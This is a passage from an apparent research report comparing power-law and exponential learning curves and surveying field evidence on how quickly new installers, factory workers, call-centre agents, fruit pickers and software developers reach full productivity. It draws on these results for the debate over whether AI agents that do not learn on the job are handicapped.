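In *Where Should Researchers Look for Strategy Discoveries*, Destefano and Gray (2016) looked for changes of method in a harder task, the video game Space Fortress. The player flies a ship around a fortress and has to hit it ten times, then twice more in quick succession, to destroy it. Mines appear and chase the ship, and the fortress takes no damage while a mine is on the screen. Nine students played 248 games each. Their average score rose in a smooth textbook curve, but none of the individual curves looked like it. They had long flat stretches,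 dips and sudden jumps, which Gray and Lindstedt call "plateaus, dips, and leaps".

One student's score levelled off after 15 hours, fell in the 19th hour and then jumped in the 20th. Destefano and Gray examined the game's records to find out why. A new mine appears five seconds after the player destroys the fortress or the previous mine. Much earlier, the student had tried destroying the fortress so quickly that no mines appeared. Mines are worth points too, so the student's score fell by about 2,000 points, or a fifth, and the student gave up the method at once. The method that eventually worked was to nearly destroy the fortress, wait for the next mine, shoot it, and finish off the fortress within a second. In the 19th hour, the student flew and aimed worse than before but destroyed as many fortresses and mines. Destefano and Gray infer that the student was practising a new way of flying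 that this method required. They had only these records, so the student may also just have had a bad day.

A discovery like this bears on whether notes can replace learning. The student took almost 20 hours to find it, but someone could now explain it to a newcomer in two sentences. Another student worked out after 25 hours that leaving the fortress one hit short saves about three points, because shooting a friendly mine supplies the missing hit. An agent could read about both tricks before its first game, which is the sort of thing Amodei has in mind.

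People who are taught a method still need practice to become good at it. One man practised mental multiplication for more than 600 sessions, and after the 500th his trainers taught him a more efficient method. At first he was slower than he would have been with the old method, and he benefited only after more practice. This result is closer to Patel's view, although a computer program would not have needed the practice.

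Performance can also dip for reasons other than a new method. *Non-random Deviations from the Power Law of Practice* (2009) followed a person's progress on a simple assembly task over a long period and traced one slump to surroundings that no longer suited the person's skill. An employer who saw only the task times might have concluded that learning had stopped.

### Forecasting week 12 from the first two weeks

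The two laws can make nearly identical predictions for a person's first weeks but very different ones for the following months. Suppose the insurance company hires a clerk to check one kind of claim form all day. A form takes her 30 minutes on the first day, 19.8 minutes on the fourth and 15 minutes on the tenth, at the end of her second week. Each law has three constants, so each can be fitted exactly to these three points. With N counting working days, the power law has A = 0, B = 30 and c = 0.3. The exponential law has A = 14.4, B = 22.2 and a = 0.35, which gives a time constant of just under three days.

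| Working day | Power law (minutes per form) | Exponential law (minutes per form) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 24.4 | 25.3 |
| 4 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
| 7 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 60 (end of week 12) | 8.8 | 14.4 |

During the first two weeks the curves are never more than a minute apart, and ordinary day-to-day variation would hide a difference that small. By the end of week 12, the exponential law predicts that she will check 33 forms in an eight-hour day, and the power law predicts 55. After a year of 250 working days, she would still take 14.4 minutes a form under the exponential law, but less than six under the power law.

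Over the 12 weeks, the share of the clerk's output due to learning is 50% on the exponential law and 62% on the power law. The two laws' predictions differ much more for the kind of agent Greenblatt describes, which learns quickly and then levels off. If the agent stays at the clerk's tenth-day speed, by the end of week 12 it is about 4% behind her on the exponential law and about 40% behind on the power law. Someone who compared the two for two weeks could not tell which of these would happen.

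Evidence from real learners gives some reason to distrust the higher forecast. In *The Power Law of Practice in adaptive training applications*, Roessingh and Hilburn (2000) wanted a formula to predict how well trainee pilots would perform at the end of their training. They tested the power law on 36 students who had played Space Fortress for between 2.5 and 16 hours. For every student, the fitted law overstated the number of fortresses destroyed, by 17% on average. It did so even though they had fitted it to each student's complete record and were not forecasting. Some of the error may come from trouble they had with the fitting procedure.

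They also point out that converting attempts into hours is a problem, because people who get faster get more practice in each hour. If A is zero, output per hour rises in a straight line indefinitely when c is 0.5, and at an increasing rate when c is higher. One of Newell and Rosenbloom's data sets, on searching for targets in a display, gave a c of 0.81. Roessingh and Hilburn consider such values implausible over any long period. The clerk's example avoids the problem by counting days instead of forms.

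The exponential forecast could easily be wrong in the other direction. If the clerk learned the layout of the form in a few days but took several months to learn how to judge doubtful claims, her improvement in the first two weeks would come mostly from learning the layout. A curve that fitted those weeks well would miss most of her later improvement. The laboratory evidence supports the exponential law for a single skill, but it takes months of records to find out how many kinds of learning a job involves.

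### Repeated tasks and varied projects

Speed on a repeated task is weak evidence about a project where the work keeps changing. In the laboratory, N is easy to count because each attempt is much like the last. The developer rebuilding the billing system may write the refund code only once. She gets faster because what she learns on one job helps with the next, and neither law specifies how different two jobs can be before this stops.

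Laboratory tasks also leave out much of what a newcomer to a project has to learn. The experimenter explains the rules, supplies the equipment and often teaches the best method, so participants start with most of the facts and access that the developer lacks on her first morning. A laboratory curve therefore mainly measures how skill grows, usually in people who are new to the task.

The developer, by contrast, has been reading and writing code for ten years. Some versions of the power law account for this by adding earlier practice to N. Under such a version, if the clerk had already spent 500 working days checking identical forms elsewhere, she would get only about 3% faster over her first 12 weeks in the new job. An agent that does not learn on the job would then have almost no handicap. But this assumes that the old and new forms are the same, and Patel disputes that kind of assumption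 with his macrophage example.

Finally, both laws describe how long a task takes. Newell and Rosenbloom restricted theirs to the time needed for a fixed task at constant quality. Roessingh and Hilburn add that the person must be able to set their own pace. A pilot flying a standard circuit around an airfield under air traffic control takes about the same time whether skilled or not. Much of a project is like this, because people wait for approvals, meetings and one another. Rosenbaum and Janczyk give the example of a violinist practising a slow movement for years without trying to finish it sooner. Once the developer understands all six of the older systems, her design for the part that records refunds will work, though it may take her just as long as it would have in her first week.

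## How much new workers' measured output rises in the first year

Some employers count what each worker produces, often because they pay by the piece. Their records cover much of what laboratory tasks leave out. They also show how much new workers first produce and how quickly their output approaches its plateau. Most of these jobs are routine because routine work is the easiest to count.

Wages are a poor substitute for output records, although they are easier to find. At the American firm Safelite, hourly pay did not rise with tenure during a new worker's first 19 months, while output rose steeply.

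### Windshield installers

Safelite was the largest installer of car glass in the United States in the mid-1990s. An installer typically drove to a customer's car to fit a new windshield, and fitted about three a day. In *Tenure and Output*, Shaw and Lazear (2007) used the firm's monthly counts for each installer from January 1994 to July 1995. They focused on 1,225 installers they could follow from the day they were hired, for up to 19 months. Safelite was then moving installers from an hourly wage to piece rates, so Shaw and Lazear could also compare the two kinds of pay.

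At Safelite, a simple average of output at each level of tenure would have overstated how much installers learned. Under hourly pay, installers who left within six months produced 37% less in their first month than those who stayed, so their leaving raised the average. For example, suppose three new installers fit one, two and three windshields a day, and none of them improves. If the slowest leaves after three months, the average rises from 2 to 2.5, which looks like a 25% gain from learning.

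Shaw and Lazear therefore used a *fixed-effects* model, which compares each installer's output in one month with the same installer's output in other months, so a slow installer's departure doesn't change anyone else's measured improvement. The model also allows for busy and slack times of year. Without this correction, the early part of the learning curve was more than 50% steeper. The model doesn't correct for the fact that installers who left had also been improving more slowly, so the results describe workers who stay, and the average new hire would probably learn somewhat less.

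Shaw and Lazear report that output rose by an average of 53% over the first year, with gains of 62% under hourly pay and 37% under piece rates. The period for the 53% gain is uncertain, because *The Role of Peers in Estimating Tenure-Performance Profiles* (De Grip, Sauermann and Sieben, 2016) cites the version published in 2008 for a gain of 53% after eight months and 82% after a year, but elsewhere gives six months for the 53%.

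The percentages are also ambiguous. The 62% appears to come from an estimate of −0.964 for the natural logarithm of first-month output, relative to output after the first year. Since e^(−0.964) is 0.38, these installers started 62% below their later level and would have to raise their output by 162% to reach it. The 37% is also a shortfall, equivalent to a rise of about 60%. The estimate for hourly pay is also very imprecise, probably because few new hires were still on hourly pay after a year. Given its margin of error, first-month output could be anywhere from 19% to 78% of the later level.

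A second regression covers all the new hires together and gives much more precise estimates. The table shows them as shares of the same workers' later output.

| Month in the job | Hired on hourly pay | Hired on piece rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 65% |
| 2 | 76% | 87% |
| 3 | 85% | 91% |
| 4 | 91% | 95% |
| 5 | 94% | 99% |
| 6 | 95% | 103% |

On these figures, output rose 73% among installers hired on hourly pay and 55% among those hired on piece rates. Both groups made most of their improvement in the first three months.

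Some of the rise may come from workers trying harder. Fixed effects remove differences between people, but they cannot show whether an installer fits more windshields because she is more skilled or is working harder. Shaw and Lazear suggest that hourly workers may have increased their effort during their first six months as they saw that people who kept their jobs earned much more. When hourly workers moved to piece rates, their output rose by 18% on average, which Shaw and Lazear attribute to effort because these workers already had the skills.

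If the piece-rate hires worked at full effort from the start and the hourly hires did not, the difference between the two groups would mean that effort accounted for about a fifth of the hourly hires' proportional rise. This is only a rough guess, because piece rates may also have attracted people who learned differently.

After the second year, output under piece rates fell from 2.9 windshields a day to 2. Shaw and Lazear think installers are unlikely to have lost their skills so quickly and suggest boredom instead. An AI agent presumably does not get bored, so comparing its output with that of long-serving workers could understate its disadvantage in skill.

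### Factory workers, call-centre agents and fruit pickers

Factory workers' output levelled off even sooner than the installers'. In *Productivity Changes without Formal Training*, Weiss (1994) studied about 2,000 new workers at three plants of a telecommunications manufacturer. Plant A assembled components, plant B small finished products and plant C large computers. The workers he measured sat at benches and largely set their own pace. For each month, Weiss calculated how much each person's output had changed since the month before and took the median change, which removes most of the effect of people leaving.

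Between the first and second months, the median worker's output rose by 11% among people hired at plant A in 1977, 19% among those hired there in 1979, 35% at plant C and 45% at plant B. Between the fifth and sixth months, no group's median rose by more than 1%. The 1977 group has longer records, and its median output fell by 1% between the sixth month and the last recorded month.

It is less clear that these workers had stopped learning. Weiss points out that they may have pressed one another not to "break the rates" by working too fast. The firm's pay scheme could have had a similar effect. New workers earned piece rates until they had produced 82.5% of an experienced worker's expected output for a calendar month. After that, their pay depended on the output of a group of about 125 people, so working faster made almost no difference to it. Nearly everyone had joined such a group by the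 third or fourth month, around the time the curves flattened. At plant A, workers who had started in the slowest quarter were still improving in the sixth month, by 5% on average, as one would expect if everybody was converging on a customary pace.

The call-centre agents studied by De Grip and colleagues had no such group pay. They answered calls from mobile-phone customers of a Dutch telephone company, and their pay changed only once a year. The company recorded how long each agent took per call, including the time spent logging it. The study follows 284 new agents, who each had about three weeks of training before starting work. They handled calls 48% faster after six months than in their first month, and 64% faster after a year.

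About two thirds of the new agents left within the year, but their departure does not seem to explain the rise, because leavers and stayers had very similar curves. Only those who left within three months improved more slowly. The average curve closely follows the logarithm of tenure, so each doubling of time in the job adds about the same amount. Monthly improvement therefore keeps shrinking, but output does not reach a definite plateau.

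The call agents became faster without clearly getting better at solving problems. Customers graded their knowledge, understanding of the question and solution, and none of these grades rose with tenure, though the survey was small. The share of customers who called back within a week rose slightly. De Grip and colleagues still found a clear overall improvement after applying a penalty for these repeat calls. An AI agent that already works quickly would gain less from this sort of learning than a person does.

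De Grip and colleagues estimate that because newcomers work more slowly than experienced agents, the company loses the equivalent of 127 hours per newcomer in the first year, about 12% of the roughly 1,090 hours worked. The loss would be much larger if a newcomer stayed at the first-month pace all year.

New agents in teams of experienced colleagues lost 102 hours, compared with 160 in less experienced teams. The difference in learning was statistically clear only in the first three months. Managers filled vacancies without involving the team leaders, so the better recruits are unlikely to have chosen the better teams. Colleagues can, for example, tell a newcomer how to find something in the computer system, and AI assistants can also pass on such advice to call-centre novices. But none of these studies subtracts the time colleagues spend helping, so a newcomer's net output may be lower than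 they suggest.

Fruit pickers show how much a measured learning curve can depend on pay. *Incentivizing Learning-By-Doing* (Graff Zivin, Kahn and Neidell, 2019) used two seasons of daily records from a California farm. It followed 555 blueberry pickers and 244 grape pickers who stayed at least ten days, so that early leavers could not distort the results. Both groups had a guaranteed hourly wage and a piece rate for output above a daily target. Blueberry pickers also received a $12 bonus for reaching the target.

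Between the first three days and the tenth, the blueberry pickers' average rose 29%, from 16.4 buckets a day to 21.2. The grape pickers' average rose about 4%, from 31.4 boxes to 32.8. Graff Zivin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the bonus, which gave blueberry pickers more reason to improve. They found that people who had picked both crops behaved much like the other pickers of whichever crop they were on, so it is unlikely that the quicker learners had simply chosen blueberries. But the bonus went to all of the blueberry pickers and none of the grape pickers, so the blueberry pickers may have improved more just because there is more to learn about picking blueberries.

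The crop also became more plentiful as the season went on. With controls for the date, blueberry pickers in the middle and upper parts of the range gained only two or three buckets over ten days. At least some of the improvement seems to come from skill. In a smaller set of hourly records, pickers with ten or more days' experience were nearly 50% faster than beginners at every hour of the day, so better pacing alone doesn't explain the difference.

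| Study | Who was measured, and how | Rise in output | When improvement slowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Lazear | 1,225 windshield installers; each worker compared with their own later output | 73% (hourly pay) and 55% (piece rates) | After three to four months |
| Weiss | About 2,000 factory workers; median monthly change in each worker's output | About 14% to 82% by the sixth month, depending on the group | After three to five months; no gains after six |
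| De Grip and colleagues | 284 call-centre agents; weekly handling times | 48% at six months, 64% at a year | After about six months, with no definite plateau |
| Graff Zivin and colleagues | 799 fruit pickers who stayed at least ten days; daily counts | 29% (blueberries) and 4% (grapes) | Around the tenth day |

### Starting productivity and time constants

These results can all be expressed as a starting productivity (s) and a time constant (τ), if each curve is treated as exponential. Because the gap to the plateau then shrinks at a constant rate, the time constant follows from the average gap in the first month (g₁) and in the third (g₃), which are two months, or 8.7 weeks, apart:

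τ = 8.7 / ln(g₁/g₃)

Installers hired on hourly pay produced 42% less in their first month than they did later, and 15% less in their third. The gap shrank by a factor of about 2.75 in two months. If it shrinks exponentially, its time constant τ is two months divided by ln 2.75 (1.01), or a little under nine weeks.

The first month's average overstates starting productivity, because a worker is already improving during that month. The curve can be extended back to the first morning:

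1 − s = g₁ · x / (1 − e^(−x)), where x = 4.33/τ

Here x is about 0.5, which raises the gap from 42% to 54% and gives a starting productivity of 0.46.

Weiss gives monthly changes in output rather than levels, so comparing the first month with the sixth means multiplying the changes. At plant B, sixth-month output was about 1.82 times first-month output (1.452 × 1.130 × 1.064 × 1.030 × 1.010). This is only approximate because the changes are medians. If output has reached its plateau by the sixth month, first-month output was about 55% of the plateau (1/1.82). The same formulas then apply.

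We have to assume a plateau for the call centre, and the one-year level is the obvious choice. Speed was 61% of that level in the first month (1/1.64) and 90% at six months (1.48/1.64). The gap shrank from 39% to 10% in about 24 weeks, so the time constant τ is about 17 weeks. The pickers' records suggest a plateau near the tenth day. If the pickers had closed 95% of the gap by then, which takes three time constants, τ was a little over three working days.

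| Group | Early output as a share of the plateau | s | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installers, hourly pay | 0.58 (first month) | 0.46 | 9 weeks |
| Installers, piece rates | 0.65 (first month) | 0.51 | 6 weeks |
| Factory workers, plant A, 1977 | 0.87 (first month) | 0.79 | 4 weeks |
| Factory workers, plant A, 1979 | 0.81 (first month) | 0.68 | 4 weeks |
| Factory workers, plant B | 0.55 (first month) | 0.36 | 6 weeks |
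| Factory workers, plant C | 0.65 (first month) | 0.45 | 5 weeks |
| Call-centre agents | 0.61 (first month) | 0.56 | 17 weeks |
| Blueberry pickers | 0.77 (first three days) | 0.65 | Under a week |
| Grape pickers | 0.96 (first three days) | 0.93 | Under a week |

The values of s are less certain than the early averages because they depend on the shape of the curve in the first days, when it is steepest. Weiss also warns that nearly all the factory workers spent part of their first month watching others, which makes the measurement for that month less precise. With controls for the date, the blueberry pickers' s would be nearer 0.9 than 0.65.

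The call centre's time constant is long partly because its new agents averaged only 24 hours a week. At that rate, 17 calendar weeks contain about as much work as ten full-time weeks, which is close to the figure for installers on hourly pay. A single exponential also fits the call centre data rather badly, because the agents improved faster than the fitted curve in the first weeks and more slowly later.

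Most of the groups produced more than half of their plateau output in the first month, and the installers reached 85% to 91% of it in the third. Patel's remark that new hires are not much use for the first few months therefore does not fit these jobs, and the ramp-up was usually much shorter than the six months that he and Amodei both mention. Neither was talking about installing windshields, however, so it matters whether people have more to learn in complicated jobs.

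### Whether complex jobs involve more learning

Shaw and Lazear expect the learning curve for a simple job to be steeper and shorter than for a complex one, and they say that their data "surely" underestimate how much workers in other occupations learn.

*A Bayesian Learning Model Fitted to a Variety of Empirical Learning Curves* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1995) shows why this might be true. It treats a job as a number of separate decisions and multiplies together how well the worker makes each one, so mistakes compound. If a newcomer makes every decision 90% as well as an expert, she produces 90% of the expert's output in a job with one decision, 59% with five, and 35% with ten. New workers in a complex job would then start with low productivity even if no single part of the job was difficult.

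Jovanovic and Nyarko fitted the model to twelve learning processes and found that the more complex ones had larger gains and took longer to learn. But they inferred complexity, meaning the number of decisions in a process, from the shape of each learning curve instead of measuring it independently. In their model, more decisions mean a larger gain, other things being equal, so the pattern supports the argument less than it first appears to.

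One of their cases is a clearly complex task, widening narrowed heart arteries. It covers about 3,100 operations at 105 clinical centres by doctors who were new to the technique. Jovanovic and Nyarko say that a surgeon's skills kept improving even after hundreds of operations, but they call the total gain modest for such a complex task. The data record whether an operation succeeded but not how long it took, so the doctors may also have become faster. Measured by success alone, they started at a fairly high level and kept learning for a long time.

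De Grip and colleagues cite a study in which Navy recruiters' performance rose by roughly 350% in the first year, which would put first-month performance at about 22% of the later level. They note that the size of the rise depends on a very poor first month.

In Weiss's factories, by contrast, plant B had the simplest jobs and the largest gains. The firm's engineers expected a typical worker to need seven weeks to learn a job there, against 12 at plant A and 15 at plant C, so plant B should have had the smallest gains if simple jobs involved less learning. Its managers had a reputation for making people work exceptionally fast, and 22% of new workers quit within six months, so effort and selection may explain some of the difference. Even so, gains also differed greatly between plants A and C, where the engineers expected similar learning times.

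Other evidence is less direct. Nembhard, in *The Effects of Task Complexity and Experience on Learning and Forgetting*, analysed 2,853 episodes of learning and forgetting at a textile plant and found that both task complexity and worker experience affected how fast people learned. Hunter (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function*, found that workers in the same job differ more in output when the job is complex. Excluding sales, the typical spread was 19% in simple jobs, 32% in moderately complex ones and 48% in highly complex ones. This leaves more room for learning in complex jobs, but the spread could also come from differences in ability that tenure would not remove.

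Employers also tend to hire people who have already trained for complex jobs. De Grip and colleagues point out that if training can substitute for learning on the job, people with more training will have less left to learn. A surgeon starts a new procedure after years of medical training, whereas many people could start installing windshields with no prior training. Some of Safelite's new hires had done the work before, but Shaw and Lazear could not tell which. A time constant of four to nine weeks is therefore probably too short for the developer rebuilding the billing system, while her starting productivity could be higher or lower than an installer's.

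## How long software developers take to become productive on a project

Almost every change a developer makes to a program goes through a system that records who made it and when. Researchers can use these records to measure ramp-up in a complicated job, which is also the job in which people use and test AI agents most. The records are an imperfect measure because changes vary much more than windshields do, and one change may take ten minutes while another takes a month.

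### Counting tasks and adjusting for difficulty

Zhou and Mockus (2010) used change records to study how developers become fluent in a project. Their basic measure of productivity was the number of tasks a developer completed per month. In three small and medium-sized projects, this number rose during a developer's first few months on the project and then levelled off. In a large project, it took up to 12 months to level off.

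When they adjusted the counts for task difficulty, the plateau disappeared, and productivity was still rising at the end of the three years they measured. They also looked at how central each task was to the project, judged by its effect on customers, the whole system, the team and future work. Centrality rose roughly linearly over the whole period.

The two measures give different results because developers take on harder work as their tenure grows. Suppose the developer at the insurance company finishes ten jobs a week both after one year and after three, but the later jobs would each take a typical colleague 50% longer. A count of jobs shows no improvement over those two years, while the adjusted measure shows a rise of 50%. The adjusted figure is only as reliable as the estimates of difficulty behind it. Managers also decide who gets the important tasks, so rising centrality partly reflects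 their trust in people they have known for longer. But if the developer's jobs really are harder and she finishes as many as before, she must have improved.

For a project that lasts weeks or a few months, the plain count is usually the better guide. Even if adjusted productivity rose steadily by half over three years, it would rise only about 4% in any three months. The adjusted measure matters more when the project includes hard design work, such as the new way of recording refunds. It also matters when an employer compares an agent with someone who has been there for three years.

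If a plateau means that 95% of the gap has closed, as we assumed for the fruit pickers, the time constant is roughly four weeks on the smaller projects (taking "a few months" as three) and up to about 17 weeks on the large one. The smaller projects then resemble Weiss's factories, and the large one the Dutch call centre.

A long ramp-up can leave an agent with a smaller handicap than a short one. If the developer starts at four jobs a week and has a time constant of five weeks, learning accounts for 48% of what she produces in 12 weeks. On the large project, with the same start but a time constant of 17 weeks, it accounts for 29%. The gap between her and her twin eventually reaches six jobs a week in both cases, but it grows much more slowly on the large project.

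### Ramp-up at Microsoft

In a 2015 predecessor to the ramp-up study mentioned at the start of this report, Rastogi and colleagues examined eight Microsoft product groups, including Windows, Office and Bing. New hires made up 14% to 49% of the developers in each group. The researchers counted each developer's "check-ins", which are changes added to the main version of the product, and the number of lines and files each developer changed. They considered a new hire ramped up on a measure once he or she reached the median for existing employees in the same group. This is a demanding standard, since half of the existing employees fall below it.

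New hires reached the median for check-ins first, then for lines and finally for files. For confidentiality, Microsoft published the times only as percentages of the longest time, not in weeks or months. The typical new hire took 32% to 45% of that time to catch up on check-ins, depending on the product group, and roughly twice as long, 68% to 100%, to catch up on files. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that a change to many files requires a broader understanding of the task. As in Zhou and Mockus's projects, developers could work at a normal pace well before they could do the full range of work.

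A quick first check-in did not reliably predict a quick ramp-up. Across the eight groups, the time to the first check-in was at most moderately correlated with the further time needed to catch up, and the correlation was usually negative. Developers who took longer to make their first check-in often needed slightly less time afterwards, perhaps because they had been learning before it.

Developers hired at middle and senior levels took about 20% longer than entry-level recruits to make their first check-in and about 22% longer to catch up on files. Companies probably give experienced people harder work and more duties besides writing code, so these delays don't show that experience is useless. In a survey completed by 411 recent hires, most groups said that already knowing the programming languages and tools had shortened their ramp-up.

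### What newcomers have to learn

Of the 405 newcomers who answered the survey's question about documentation, 267 said that poor documentation had delayed their first check-in. Another 75 said it had sped up their first check-in, which suggests that some people misread the question. Newcomers complained that documents were out of date or scattered across different places and formats. They also lost time getting permissions, setting up their computers, and working on old code or code that other people's work depended on.

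These complaints support both sides of the argument between Patel and Amodei. Much of the newcomers' delay came from missing information or administrative problems, which an agent would not need months of practice to overcome. But the information was often not in the documents, so an agent that prepared by reading them would have missed it too.

Interviews give a similar picture. *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (Sim and Holt, 1998) compares joining a software team to emigrating for work, because the newcomer has to learn the job, the local customs and sometimes a new language. Sim and Holt interviewed only four of these "software immigrants" for this exploratory study, so it describes their experience but doesn't measure how long ramp-up takes. *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape*, a later study by Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues, covered 18 newcomers on 18 projects and,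 according to Rastogi and colleagues, emphasised mentors and good documentation. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021), based on interviews with 32 developers and 15 managers, found that the tasks newcomers get affect their learning, confidence and relations with the team.

*Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5* (He, Shen and Zhang, 2023) describes research on ramp-up at Google. According to a summary in DX's *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, new engineers there named three main obstacles: learning a new technology, poor or missing documentation, and finding the person who knew the answer. Experienced recruits preferred to learn by starting on real work rather than through tutorials.

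Google also compared its output records with more than 3,000 new engineers' own ratings of how well they had ramped up. As these ratings rose, engineers submitted more lines of code and spent less coding time on each line, but both measures were too erratic to judge any one person by. *No Silver Bullets* (Flournoy, Lee and Wu, 2025) found the same problem in data on how long 11,398 people in 216 organisations took to finish tasks. Each person's times had so much unexplained variation that a single observation is a poor guide to what is typical for that person. When a manager watches one new hire for a few weeks, as Patel did with his editors, the apparent learning curve may therefore be mostly chance.

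When Google moved its onboarding online at the start of the pandemic, new engineers took three to six weeks longer to ramp up. The pandemic disrupted much else, but they presumably had the same code and documents as before, and they had clearly lost easy contact with colleagues. In the 2017 Microsoft study, Rastogi and colleagues found that new hires did better at first if they worked near the core development team or had been interns. Both advantages shrank with time but did not vanish.

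### The cost to colleagues

Colleagues who teach newcomers have less time for their own work. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is known as *Brooks's law*. Training is one reason, and another is that a larger team has to spend more time coordinating.

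Training alone can produce the effect. Suppose the developer joins three veterans at the insurance company who each finish ten jobs a week. She improves along the same curve as before. In her first week, helping her costs the veterans ten jobs between them, and this cost falls by two jobs each week. (The cost is made up, like the rest of her figures.)

| Week | Jobs she finishes | Jobs the veterans lose | Net effect on the team | Running total |
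|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 10 | −5.4 | −5.4 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 8 | −2.5 | −7.9 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | +0.4 | −7.5 |
| 4 | 7.0 | 4 | +3.0 | −4.5 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 2 | +5.6 | +1.0 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 0 | +8.0 | +9.0 |

If 120 jobs remained when she arrived, the veterans could have finished them alone in four weeks. With her, the team would still have four or five jobs left at that point and would finish a little over half a day late. If three newcomers arrived together and each needed as much help, the veterans would get none of their own work done in the first week, and the project would finish about a day and a half late. But if 300 jobs remained, adding the developer would let the team finish in just under nine weeks instead of ten. Whether Brooks's law holds therefore depends on how much work is left when the newcomer arrives.

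If her twin never got faster and kept needing as much help as in her first week, the team would finish about six fewer jobs every week than it would without her. An agent would have the same effect if someone had to explain the project to it again every morning. The share of output due to learning leaves out this loss because it counts only the worker's own output. Written notes can prevent much of the loss, since a veteran has to write them only once.

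The same arithmetic shows why a developer can become "net productive" before she is fully productive. From the third week, the developer in the table adds more output than she takes away. By the fifth, she has made up for the earlier net loss, though she is still at about three quarters of her plateau.

### Whether AI assistants shorten ramp-up

An AI assistant can answer many of a newcomer's questions without taking up a veteran's time. *Building AI-Intensive Software with AI* (2026) describes one built for this purpose, which finds the relevant parts of a project's code and bases its answers on them. The best evidence that such tools work comes from Microsoft. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) reports that an assistant called FirstMate cut the time to a new developer's first *pull request* (a proposed change that colleagues review before it becomes part of the program) by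 65%. It did so by automating the set-up of the developer's computer, the search for documents and the first tour of the code.

A 65% cut in the time to a first pull request suggests that most of that time is spent waiting for facts and access. Based on Microsoft's seven-day target, the cut would save four or five days, which is little compared with a ramp-up of several months. The earlier Microsoft study also found that a quick start hardly predicted a quick ramp-up.

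Another experiment by Houck and colleagues also suggests that early changes matter. An organisation of about 4,000 developers gave some new hires a trivial first task, partly to see whether it could game the measure. These hires made their first pull request 30% sooner, as expected, but they also made 23% more pull requests than a control group over their first twelve months. In interviews, they said that the first request had made them set up their tools and learn how the team worked. Houck and colleagues give few details of the method, and some of these developers may just have got used to splitting their work into smaller requests. If the effect is real, part of a newcomer's slowness comes from not having been through the whole process once, and an agent could go through it in minutes.

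Controlled trials have measured tasks much shorter than a ramp-up. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), developers who used AI assistants had a 30.7% lower median completion time on a programming task. Many participants did not know the technology involved, and they reported that the assistants made it easier to get started. The result fits Amodei's view that a model's broad training can replace some of what a newcomer lacks, at least for widely used technology.

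If AI assistants help newcomers more than veterans, newcomers start out more productive and have less left to learn on the job. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises some evidence that they do. In trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large American company, assistants raised output by an average of 26%, but most of the gain went to junior developers. Senior developers who knew their code gained little or nothing. In the study that Patel mentioned to Amodei, AI tools slowed down developers who were also experienced and working on their own projects. However, these comparisons mix general experience with time on the project, since a junior developer may have worked on the same program for two years and a senior one may have just joined. The tools have also improved considerably since then.

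A more recent Microsoft study separates the two. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares weeks in which engineers used Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI with weeks in which the same engineers used neither. Among engineers with 5 to 15 years at Microsoft, using the tools three days a week was associated with 21.5% more completed pull requests. The increase was much larger among those in their first year and also larger among those with the longest tenure, so it did not shrink steadily with tenure.

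The researchers distrust the first-year result because new hires complete more pull requests every month whether or not they use AI, and also tend to take up new tools during that time. They tried to avoid this problem by excluding anyone who had been there less than six months, but they warn that some of the remaining first-year engineers may still have been ramping up. So far, the evidence is that assistants shorten the first days of a job and speed up work with unfamiliar technology, but none of these studies measures whether developers reach their plateau any sooner.

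### Where "six months" and "eight months" come from

People often say that a new employee needs six or eight months to become fully productive. The eight-month figure usually comes from the *2012 Allied Workforce Mobility Survey* by Allied Van Lines, a moving company. The survey, which was mainly about relocating staff between cities, asked 500 American human-resources employees online how long new hires took to reach full productivity. The average answer was eight months, but a quarter said three months or less, and 27% said a year or more.

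Most of these respondents had no records to consult, since 58% of their companies did not measure new hires' productivity. The survey covered every kind of job, so a respondent could have had both a warehouse worker and a chief engineer in mind. InsuranceNewsNet's *Allied HR IQ Announces Onboarding and Retention Results* reports that the 2013 survey again gave about eight months. The answer is stable, but it could still be a guess that respondents repeated.

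The commonly quoted figure of six months has several sources. One is *The Cost of Brain Drain* (2014), a report by Oxford Economics for the insurer Unum. HRreview quotes its average of 28 weeks to reach "optimum productivity". Oxford Economics asked more than 500 British firms in five sectors, including technology, about staff earning at least £25,000 a year. Firms thought that recruits from the same sector needed 15 weeks, those from another sector 32 weeks, and new graduates 40 weeks, while people who had been out of work needed a full year. The developer with ten years' experience might belong in the first group, in which case she would need about half the time usually quoted.

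Oxford Economics also converted these times into weeks of lost output, using the firms' descriptions of how steadily each kind of recruit learns. Technology firms lost 5.9 weeks of work on a recruit from the same sector and 21.4 weeks on a new graduate. For graduates and people from other sectors, the loss averages about half of the ramp-up time. A steady rise from zero output on the first day to full productivity at the end of the ramp-up would give the same result, so the calculation appears to assume that these recruits produce nothing at first. If so, the lost weeks can't be used to estimate how productive they are when they start.

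Other versions of the figure are about managers, executives or graduates. In a review of *The First 90 Days*, a management book by Michael Watkins, Marshall questions its claim that a new manager takes 6.2 months to break even and says that such a number "isn't measurable". Breaking even also means only that a manager has contributed as much as he or she has cost, which in the example above happened in the fifth week, well before full productivity. According to McKinsey's *It really isn’t about 100 days*, 62% of executives hired from outside said they had needed at least six months to have a real impact, against 25% of those promoted from within. In a survey on executives reported in Amble's *The slow pace of onboarding* (2008), about a third of respondents said six to nine months. HRreview's *Graduate hires take 6 months to add value to businesses* takes its figure from a survey of 500 firms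 by mthree, a recruitment and retraining company.

Mellon Financial's ramp-up times are also estimates. According to PLANSPONSOR's *External Hires Take Longer To Catch-On*, Mellon asked 67 respondents how long people took to become productive in eight kinds of job. They estimated 20 weeks for a professional hired from outside and 12 for one who moved from elsewhere in the company. The difference suggests that getting to know the company accounts for a good part of ramp-up, but it is based on two guesses.

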